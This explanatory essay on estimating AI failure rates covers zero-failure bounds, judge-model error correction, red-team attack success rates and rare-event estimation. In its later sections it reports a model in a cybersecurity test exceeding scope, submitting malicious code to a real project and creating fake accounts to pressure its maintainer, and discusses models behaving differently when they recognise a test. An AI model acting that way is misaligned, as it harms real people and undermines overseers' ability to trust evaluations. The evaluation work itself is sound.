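In cases like these, the planner should divide the outputs into a few classes before launch, even if every rate is still a guess. The shop could let the bot answer routine questions and send all exceptions to its staff. This would cut the bot's expected loss from $3,045 a month to $45. The shop would still have to pay for the staff's time and mistakes, but it wouldn't need to know how often the bot gets exceptions wrong.

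## How much evidence it takes to check a default

To check a default failure probability, a planner runs the system, counts the failures and compares the result with the default. The comparison supports a conclusion about real use only if six premises hold:

- The planner has defined failure.
- Someone notices the failures.
- The test inputs resemble real use.
- The trials are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.
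- The system stays the same.
- There are enough trials.

If the other five hold, the number of trials is a matter of arithmetic.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop tests its support bot on n questions and the bot gets none of them wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

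(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 replies a month |
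|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | about a day |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9 days |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 3 months |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 250 years |

The default of 0.1 is therefore easy to test for ordinary errors. If a reply takes three minutes to check, one person can check 29 in an hour and a half. Checking 3 million would take that person about 75 working years. Even testing a probability of 0.001 per reply, the figure for a customer-data leak in Gooen's support-bot example, takes 3,000 clean replies.

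A good bot can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no mistakes in 29 questions. If its true failure rate is 5%, it has only a 23% chance of passing. With 200 questions, the shop could allow up to 12 mistakes and still conclude that the rate is below 10%, and the same bot would pass about 80% of the time.

The rule of three gives an upper bound, which people sometimes misread as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for medical scans that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The bound is 1.8%, or 12 times the known risk of the older dye, though there was no evidence that the new dye was more dangerous. Starting from a prior centered on the old risk, they put the next patient's chance of a reaction at 0.022%. Drug safety staff face the same problem when they use 3/n to assign a frequency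 to a side effect that never occurred in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

### The original argument about software

Butler and Finelli (1993) showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing takes too long to confirm very low failure probabilities. Suppose an aircraft's software may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. At that limit, it would fail on average about once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

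Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a failure-free period. Someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours without seeing a failure. Requirements this strict can be reasonable, since a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours still implies about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

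Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if an output's probability is far below 1/n, plain sampling of n outputs will almost always miss it. Such a sample can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from a far smaller one. To measure probabilities as low as one in a billion in very small models, they drew about 4 billion samples for each model and type of input. They also studied methods that need far fewer samples.

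Language models can answer test questions much faster than customers ask them, which gives them an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets even their strict requirement if it receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which is nearly all of the work for a support bot. Butler and Finelli noted that this step often takes longer than running the program.

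### Definitions and judges

The planner has to decide which borderline answers count as failures before anyone can check them. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model and human raters graded the same answers to legal questions. The humans rejected 28.0% and the model rejected 37.9%, partly because the model rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. If a shop's requirement doesn't address vague replies, two careful graders can report very different failure rates for the same bot.

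Because human checking is slow, planners often have a second language model judge the outputs. The judge will miss some failures and wrongly flag some good outputs. If it catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good outputs, then:

reported rate = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the bot's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies. In 1,000 replies, it flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 50 of the 990 good replies. The reported rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. The judge overestimates the rate because good replies are so common that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the failures it misses. If more than a third of replies were failures, the same judge would underestimate the rate.

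The planner can solve the equation for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in terms of a failure rate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives back the true rate of 0.01.

The correction works well only if the planner knows f accurately. If the planner believes the judge wrongly flags 4% of good replies instead of 5%, the corrected rate more than doubles to 2.2%. At 6%, it falls below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge that wrongly flagged 3.2% of cases in a set with known answers, and set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%.

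People have to label some outputs themselves to estimate c and f, and those labels might be more useful without the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the true failure rate is 1%, the formula implies that using the judge in the example makes the confidence interval about 2.6 times as wide as counting failures in the human-labeled replies alone, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other replies. If the true rate is 10%, using the judge makes the interval about 11% narrower. This judge could help to check a default of 0.1, but it would make a check of 0.01 less precise.

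Setting f high to be cautious can also make the corrected failure rate too low. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening program for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The child's estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

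### How wrong judges are in practice

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a human annotator on 855 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply came from an agent with a memory of earlier tasks and the other from the same agent without that memory. The table also includes the legal answers from *Beyond Case Law*.

| Outputs | Failures caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Failure rate according to people | Failure rate according to the judge |
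|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without memory | 95% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| Replies with memory | 99% | 17% | 20.7% | 33.6% |
| Legal answers | 97% | 15% | 28.0% | 37.9% |

For the replies without memory, the failure rate was just under 0.1 according to the human labels, but a planner who trusted the judge would conclude that a default of 0.1 was too low.

These results also show why a planner can't reuse a judge's error rates on a different system. Correcting the result for replies with memory using error rates measured on replies without memory gives a failure rate of 32%, but the annotator found 21%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when failures become more or less common, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias comparisons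 between them.

Other judges are too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether replies respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. Under one set of instructions, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false flag. Adding examples to the instructions reduced the ratio to about five to one, so a judge's errors need to be measured again even if only its prompt changes.

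Judges do worst on outputs unlike those that developers used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on replies that models gave under deliberate attack, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, so the sample was harder than ordinary traffic and can't show how many harmful replies judges miss.

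*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a company's study of its own agent for taking food and drink orders, reports the most worrying case of missed failures. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the automatic check caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the check reported no failures.

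The judge flagged suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, mostly about the agent mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had no category for such errors, so it recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice". The pass/fail check didn't use the judge's scores anyway; it was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the correction formula can't recover the true failure rate from a check that always reports zero.

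A record with no detected failures is weak evidence if the check misses many of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. If a check catches 22% of failures and never flags a good reply, 299 trials without a flag show only that the true failure rate is below about 4.5% (0.01 divided by 0.22). Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 1,360 trials. The shop can measure c, the share of failures the check catches, by planting known errors among the replies, as long as they resemble the errors the bot really makes.

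### Test questions and real questions

A system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can't support claims about reliability, especially when their questions differ from the ones users ask. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about older software, noting that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another.

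Test questions that don't match real ones can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the shop's staff write 299 test questions, all of them routine, and the bot answers every one correctly. If 10% of real questions are about exceptions to the refund policy, the bot could still get every one of those wrong. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the failure rate, but that limit applies only to routine questions. The overall failure rate could be almost 11% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1).

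The shop can test routine questions and exceptions separately and weight the results by how often customers ask each kind. This takes more trials, because each kind needs its own set. Until real customers arrive, the shop also has to guess these frequencies, which make up the operational profile.

### Failures that come in groups

Replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. A bot that misreads a customer's order in its first reply may repeat the mistake in the next nine, so ten replies from one conversation provide less information about the failure rate than ten from separate conversations.

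Statisticians describe this with the within-group correlation ρ, which is 0 if the replies are independent and 1 if all the replies in a conversation share the same result. For n replies in groups of m:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 1,000 replies come from conversations of ten replies each, and replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The divisor is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the replies provide about as much evidence as 270 independent ones. If all 1,000 are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.1%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if the replies were independent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 1,100 replies, all correct, instead of 299.

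Groups also arise when several test questions concern the same document, or when a tester asks one question many times. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Miller's 2024 report for Anthropic recommends error margins that account for such groups in language-model evaluations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this by repeatedly drawing random sets of scientific papers, keeping all the judgments about each paper together. Each round also varied the judge's error rates, so the final interval reflects uncertainty about both the sample of papers and those rates.

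A clean record gives no information about ρ, because the planner can't tell whether failures cluster until some occur. The safest approach is to treat each conversation as one trial. A hundred clean conversations then show that fewer than about 3% of conversations contain a failure, whatever the correlation within them. This still assumes that the conversations are independent, which would be false for an agent that remembers earlier customers.

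### Changes to the system

Every trial has to test the same system, but developers usually change the system to fix a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

After fixing the bot, the shop needs new questions for the final test. If it reran the same 299 questions after each fix until the bot got them all right, the clean result would not support a bound of 1%, because the developers would have fitted the bot to those particular questions.

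Fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control program whose developers corrected each fault they found. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the program's estimated average time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less.

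*A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because their owners often update or withdraw them without notice. If the shop's bot changes every month and gives 1,000 replies a month, no version will produce enough data to rule out a failure rate below 0.3%. The judge also has to stay the same, since an update can change its error rates.

### Adding beliefs to a clean record

When tests are too small, a planner may want to combine them with prior knowledge, but the result can depend heavily on the prior. For the 167 scan patients, Winkler and colleagues found that priors meant to express no knowledge gave upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%.

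Conservative Bayesian inference extends the earlier worst-case method to test results, so the planner doesn't have to choose a complete prior. The planner uses whichever prior fits the stated beliefs and gives the highest failure probability after the test. For the planner who was 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.01, the worst case was about 6% before testing. It falls to about 1.2% after 10 trials without a failure, and to just over 1.0% after 100.

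After that, more clean trials hardly help. The first few rule out a bot that always or often fails, which was the main source of the 6%. But the stated belief also lets the planner be almost certain that the rate is exactly 0.01, and if the prior gives no probability to lower rates, no number of clean trials can bring the estimate below 0.01. To support a smaller number, the planner has to justify some belief in smaller rates before testing.

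Believing that the system might be perfect can greatly lower the estimated chance of failure. Suppose the shop is 95% sure that the short program that blocks any reply with the wrong number of refund days has no flaws. After 100 clean trials, the worst-case chance that it fails on the next one is about 0.02%, compared with a bound of 3% from the rule of three. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 95%, so the shop needs a good reason for that figure.

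Belief may come from earlier success with similar systems. Zhao and colleagues studied how a developer's record could support a claim that a new program is perfect. They note that nobody can observe perfection in the earlier programs either, only long periods without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for how much confidence such a record justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The table applies this to a company whose earlier bots all had failure rates below 0.01. The last two columns give the worst-case chance that a new bot fails on its next reply.

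| Earlier successful bots | Chance that the new bot's rate is below 0.01 | Worst case before testing | Worst case after 100 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 86% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

The company's record makes a large difference before testing and very little afterward. The 86% is probably too high, because it treats the new bot as a random draw from the same group as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A new bot may use a different model, refund policy and instructions, and any of these could matter more than having the same developer.

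### What would count against a default

A planner may set a default of 0.1 high on purpose, without expecting 10% of replies to be wrong. If the shop then finds one wrong reply in 100, that is a good reason to replace 0.1 in the budget, but it doesn't show that choosing 0.1 was a mistake.

If the true failure rate were the default 0.1, the shop would have only about a 4% chance of finding 16 or more wrong replies in 100. Finding 16 would be reasonable evidence that the default understates the risk, provided the checks satisfy the other premises. The shop should make the same comparison for each kind of question, since the bot in the earlier example got about 4% of all questions wrong but 30% of exceptions.

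The broader claim that 0.1 is conservative for language models in general is harder to test, because any default allows some exceptions and a single bad bot could be one of them. The claim becomes testable if its author says how often the default may be too low. Suppose the author allows it to be too low for 1 system in 20. A researcher could then choose 20 systems, fix the unit and the definition of failure, and measure each system's rate accurately. If four or more exceeded 0.1, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since it would happen less than 2% of the time if the claim were true. Gooen doesn't give such a frequency, so no particular number of bad systems would contradict the claim.

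A test can show that a prior is too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the prior assigns a probability to every possible result. Under Beta(8, 80), the chance of 100 replies without a mistake is about 0.2%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that this prior is too pessimistic for the bot. Under Beta(1, 9), the same result has a chance of about 8% and would be only mildly surprising. A planner who wants to learn from good results as well as bad ones should therefore write down a prior before testing.

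For very small defaults, the difficulty is reversed. Butler and Finelli observed that experiments can show that a model of software failure is wrong, but can never confirm it at extremely low failure rates. If a planner assumes that the bot leaks customer data in one reply in a million, a single leak in the first 1,000 replies would be strong evidence against the assumption, which gives such a leak only a 0.1% chance. But 1,000 replies without a leak would be little evidence for it, since a bot that leaked data 100 times as often would still have a 90% chance of leaking nothing in that many replies.

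## Red-team results as estimates of failure

Red-team tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which the system fails. This rate applies only when someone is trying to cause a failure. Most users are not, which limits how well it can replace a planner's default.

To convert it, the planner needs h, the share of inputs in real use that are hostile:

failure rate in use = h × attack success rate + (1 − h) × ordinary failure rate

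Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get the shop's support bot to promise a refund that the policy forbids, and 60 succeed, for an attack success rate of 30%. The bot also makes this mistake in 1% of its replies to ordinary customers. If 1 message in 200 is an attack, the failure rate in use is 0.005 × 0.30 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. If 1 message in 10 is an attack, the failure rate is 3.9%.

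The red team can't estimate h, the share of messages that are hostile, because all of its messages are hostile. That share can also change. If a customer posts a trick online that works 80% of the time, and hostile messages rise to 5% of the total, the failure rate in use reaches about 5% without any change to the bot.

Attackers also choose the failures that pay best. In the first case, 1,000 replies contain about 11.5 wrong promises, and attackers cause only 1.5 of them. But if a wrong promise costs the shop $200 when made to an attacker and $20 when made to an honest customer, attackers account for 60% of the loss. The shop should therefore budget for hostile and ordinary failures separately.

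The failure rate in use can be higher than the attack success rate, because some failures involve things the testers never asked about. A bot that resists every attempt to extract a refund may still misquote the opening hours.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

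1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per try, this gives 9.6% over 10 tries, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500.

Real prompts don't follow this formula, because some work far more often than others. Suppose the 1% is an average over a large pool in which one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do. Picking one prompt at random and repeating it 100 times gives a 1% chance of success, while picking a new prompt for each of the 100 tries gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

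Measured rates vary widely too. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gives harmful replies to requests it should refuse. The rate was 2.6% for disinformation, 3.8% for harassment and 0.25% for illegal goods. The average of 2.2% would imply an 89% chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 tries. The separate rates imply chances of 93%, 98% and 22%, which average 71%. Using the average rate always overstates the chance of success for someone who repeats one randomly chosen prompt, provided the tries at that prompt are independent.

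Attackers who learn from each refusal raise the probability of failure, since their tenth try may be better than their first. A shop that blocks an account after several suspicious messages lowers it. A red team can capture the effect of learning, at least for its own testers, by reporting the share of targets on which they succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 tries.

### Comparing published success rates

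A success rate of 1% per try and one of 63% within 100 tries can describe the same model. Published tests also differ in size and in their definition of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites the first two tests in the table. The third comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All three tested for misbehavior by the model, which is a broader category than successful attacks by users.

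| Model | Trials | Failures | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 100,000 | 0.17% | A monitor flagged the reply as deceptive |
| A version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme | 2,800 | 0 | The model graded work wrongly |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9, or 21% | The model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organizations |

The first rate is precise as a count of flags, but its accuracy depends on the monitor's errors. By the rule of three, the second result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.1%. The third has a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. Nobody could rank the three models from these figures, because each faced a different test.

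Small changes in the definition of success can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues used a classifier to score stories for toxicity. For one opening line, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the failure rate from 0.004% to 0.029%.

A measured failure rate also depends on where the test starts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed one of the 43 runs from a particular point. Mythos 5 went on to attack a real software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These rates compare the models fairly in that situation, but 83% isn't the chance of an attack in a new run. If only 3% of new runs reached that point, an attack would follow in about 2.5% of all new runs.

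### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A shop might test 1,000 prompts without a failure and then receive a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the small test by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that produces the behavior once in 1,000 tries will probably look safe after one try, but its elicitation probability of 0.1% shows that it carries some risk.

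The method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts in real use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of one harmful reply.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
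5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, and it is forecast to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

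| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The same line gives a forecast for all the prompts together. If users send each of n prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

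Giving each prompt its own probability of success avoids the error of applying one average rate to every try. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one success across all prompts can be high even when no single prompt works often.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the sampled prompts instead of only the ten riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time,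 compared with 34% for the new method.

The forecasts were much closer in a smaller experiment that measured the probabilities by sampling replies, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. But sampling takes a lot of work, because at 100 replies per prompt, a test set of 1,000 prompts produces 100,000 replies for a person or program to judge.

The method also did fairly well without hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions, each with one power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

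Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and their line depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can change its slope. A more serious limit for red teams is that the forecast assumes prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts, whereas attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. The method can correct for a small test, but not for testers less skilled than the real attackers.

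### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test but still happen often when a model is widely used. Liu and colleagues note that people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times daily.

Several recent methods of estimating such probabilities build on Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs. One of their approaches is importance sampling, which tests risky inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop's customers has lost a receipt, but the shop makes lost receipts half of its 1,000 test questions. The bot gets 100 of those 500 wrong. Each wrong answer counts as 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, of a failure, so lost receipts add (100 × 1/500)/1,000 = 0.02% to the overall failure rate.

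Wu and Hilton point out that any red-team method can produce a probability in this way if the tester can calculate the correction. That would solve the conversion problem from the start of this section. But the correction requires knowing how often each attack occurs in real use, which is the same missing information as h, only in more detail.

Wu and Hilton defined the input distribution in their experiments, so they knew how often each input occurred. Each method could run the model 65,536 times to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extend it to rarer cases. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that triggers the output. The experiments covered only very small models and outputs of a single token (a word or part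 of one).

Estimates of zero make these methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is infinite when q is zero. They therefore used true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice, to adjust the estimates before scoring. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

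The relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates can decide which method scores best. Under Wu and Hilton's formula, an estimate ten times too low is penalized almost five times as much as one ten times too high. With a penalty like this, an older method that tends to overestimate scored better than the one Parulekar and Liu developed. With equal penalties, theirs scored better on two of three models and tied on the third. A planner who wants the most accurate estimate must therefore first decide how conservative it should be. The evidence comes from the same tiny models and single-token outputs as before, and the rarest "true" probabilities are based on only about four observed cases each.

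Liu and colleagues estimated failure rates for complete replies using weighted ensemble sampling, which starts many replies to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, the method copies the partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the replies' weights to keep the total probability the same. Suppose 4 of 100 partial replies look risky. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share a weight of 4%, or 0.08% each. If 10 of the copies end in failure and no other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 0.8%.

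The gain over plain sampling was modest. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples. Grouping partial replies by their toxicity so far was worse than plain sampling, which would have needed only 38% as many samples for the same precision. Toxicity early in a story is a poor predictor of how the story will end. Random grouping was worse still. The better versions used the model's internal values, which companies that sell model access usually keep private.

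On Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage of Liu and colleagues' method over plain sampling depended on how rare the failure was. With 1,024 replies to the disinformation request, plain sampling would have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, and they report 0.52 for their method. For illegal goods, the rarest of the three failures, their method's standard deviation was less than half that of plain sampling. They repeated each estimate only five times, so these comparisons are rough.

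Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, saves much more but needs two versions of a model, typically one from before and one from after training that made a failure rarer. ALE first reverses the effect of that training and keeps pushing the model in the same direction until failures become common. It then uses unlabeled samples to choose a strength for this push at which the failure rate still changes steadily. Finally, it labels one batch of outputs at that strength and uses the probabilities of the failed outputs to calculate how fast the failure rate falls as the push weakens.

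In the main example, a model had to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. The trained model was 5.5 steps from that strength. If each step toward the trained model divided the failure rate by 6, that model would fail about 6 times in a million. If each step divided the rate by only 5, it would fail about 17 times in a million, so a small error in this factor causes a large error in the estimate.

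ALE's estimates came within a factor of 3 of the rates found by direct sampling in 37 of 41 cases. Some of those rates were as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of labeled outputs at such rates, while ALE takes about 1,000, plus a larger number of unlabeled ones. The largest errors were on longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms. One estimate there was five times too high and another was eight times too low. Importance sampling from the same batches did worse than ALE when the amplified model rarely produced the relevant kind of failure, and one of its estimates was about 1/77 of the true rate.

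Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model on short coding tasks. A company that trains its own models could use ALE to check whether the training worked, but a company that rents a model can't, because it has neither the model's earlier version nor the token probabilities.

### Guarantees for whole conversations

Another approach is to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the chance that a model stays safe against any attack within stated limits. If this minimum is at least p for each turn of a conversation, multiplying across k turns gives a simple guarantee of pᵏ. At 90% per turn, the guarantee falls to 12% after 20 turns, as it did for a task of 20 steps.

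*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups and calculating separate guarantees for staying in a group and for moving to another. This roughly doubles the simple guarantee, and would raise 12% to about 24%. In experiments, all six models were safer than their guarantees required. A 24% guarantee is strictly conservative, but it is consistent with a bot that stays safe in 30% of conversations and with one that stays safe in 99%, so it is of little use in a budget.

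### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of its tests as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 10%. If the two rates are swapped, the measured rate is 8.2% and the rate in use is 1%. Without knowing how recognition affects the model, a planner can't tell whether the test result is too high or too low.

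A cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to estimate failure rates from red-team results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. At the time, the institute ran such tests with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

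*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to examine whether the model could be defended on the grounds that it believed the people were simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

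These findings weaken the excuse that a model misbehaved only because it thought it was being tested. They also make it risky to correct a failure rate by removing every run in which the model mentions a test, because the model may be justifying something it would have done anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

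That advice is sound for deciding whether a model is capable of a certain kind of misbehavior. The incident provides another reason to follow it, because the model can treat real people as simulated, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic describes four earlier incidents in which an evaluation told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A planner therefore can't assume that misbehavior that depends on a belief in a simulation will happen only in tests.

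Good behavior in a red-team test is harder to interpret than bad behavior. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four leading models and confirmed no cases of research sabotage. The models may be ones that would never sabotage research, or they may have recognized the test and behaved well while it lasted.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between model versions. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. A planner can expect some of the improvement to carry over to real use if training caused it, but the lower failure rate may apply only to tests if the cause was awareness.

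### Counting one adversarial failure as three

When a planner updates a prior, the Delegation Risk Framework counts a failure caused by a red team as three ordinary failures and a harmless random error as 0.7 of one. Gooen's only reason for the higher weight is that adversarial failures are "more concerning".

Suppose the shop tests its bot on 200 ordinary questions and finds 2 failures, then attacks it 50 times and succeeds 10 times. Starting from Beta(1, 9), the rule adds 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 failures and 238 successes, which gives Beta(33, 247), with a mean of 11.8%. If 1 message in 200 is hostile, the conversion formula gives a failure rate in use of 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.1%, so the rule overstates the rate by a factor of more than ten.

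The estimate also depends on how long the red team works, so more testing can make the bot look worse even if the attack success rate doesn't change. If the testers make 100 attacks and 20 succeed, the attack success rate is still 20%, but the rule now gives Beta(63, 287), which raises the mean to 18%.

The correct weight follows from the conversion formula. With A attacks and N ordinary tests, each successful attack adds h/A to the estimated failure rate in use, and each ordinary failure adds (1 − h)/N. One successful attack should therefore count as this many ordinary failures:

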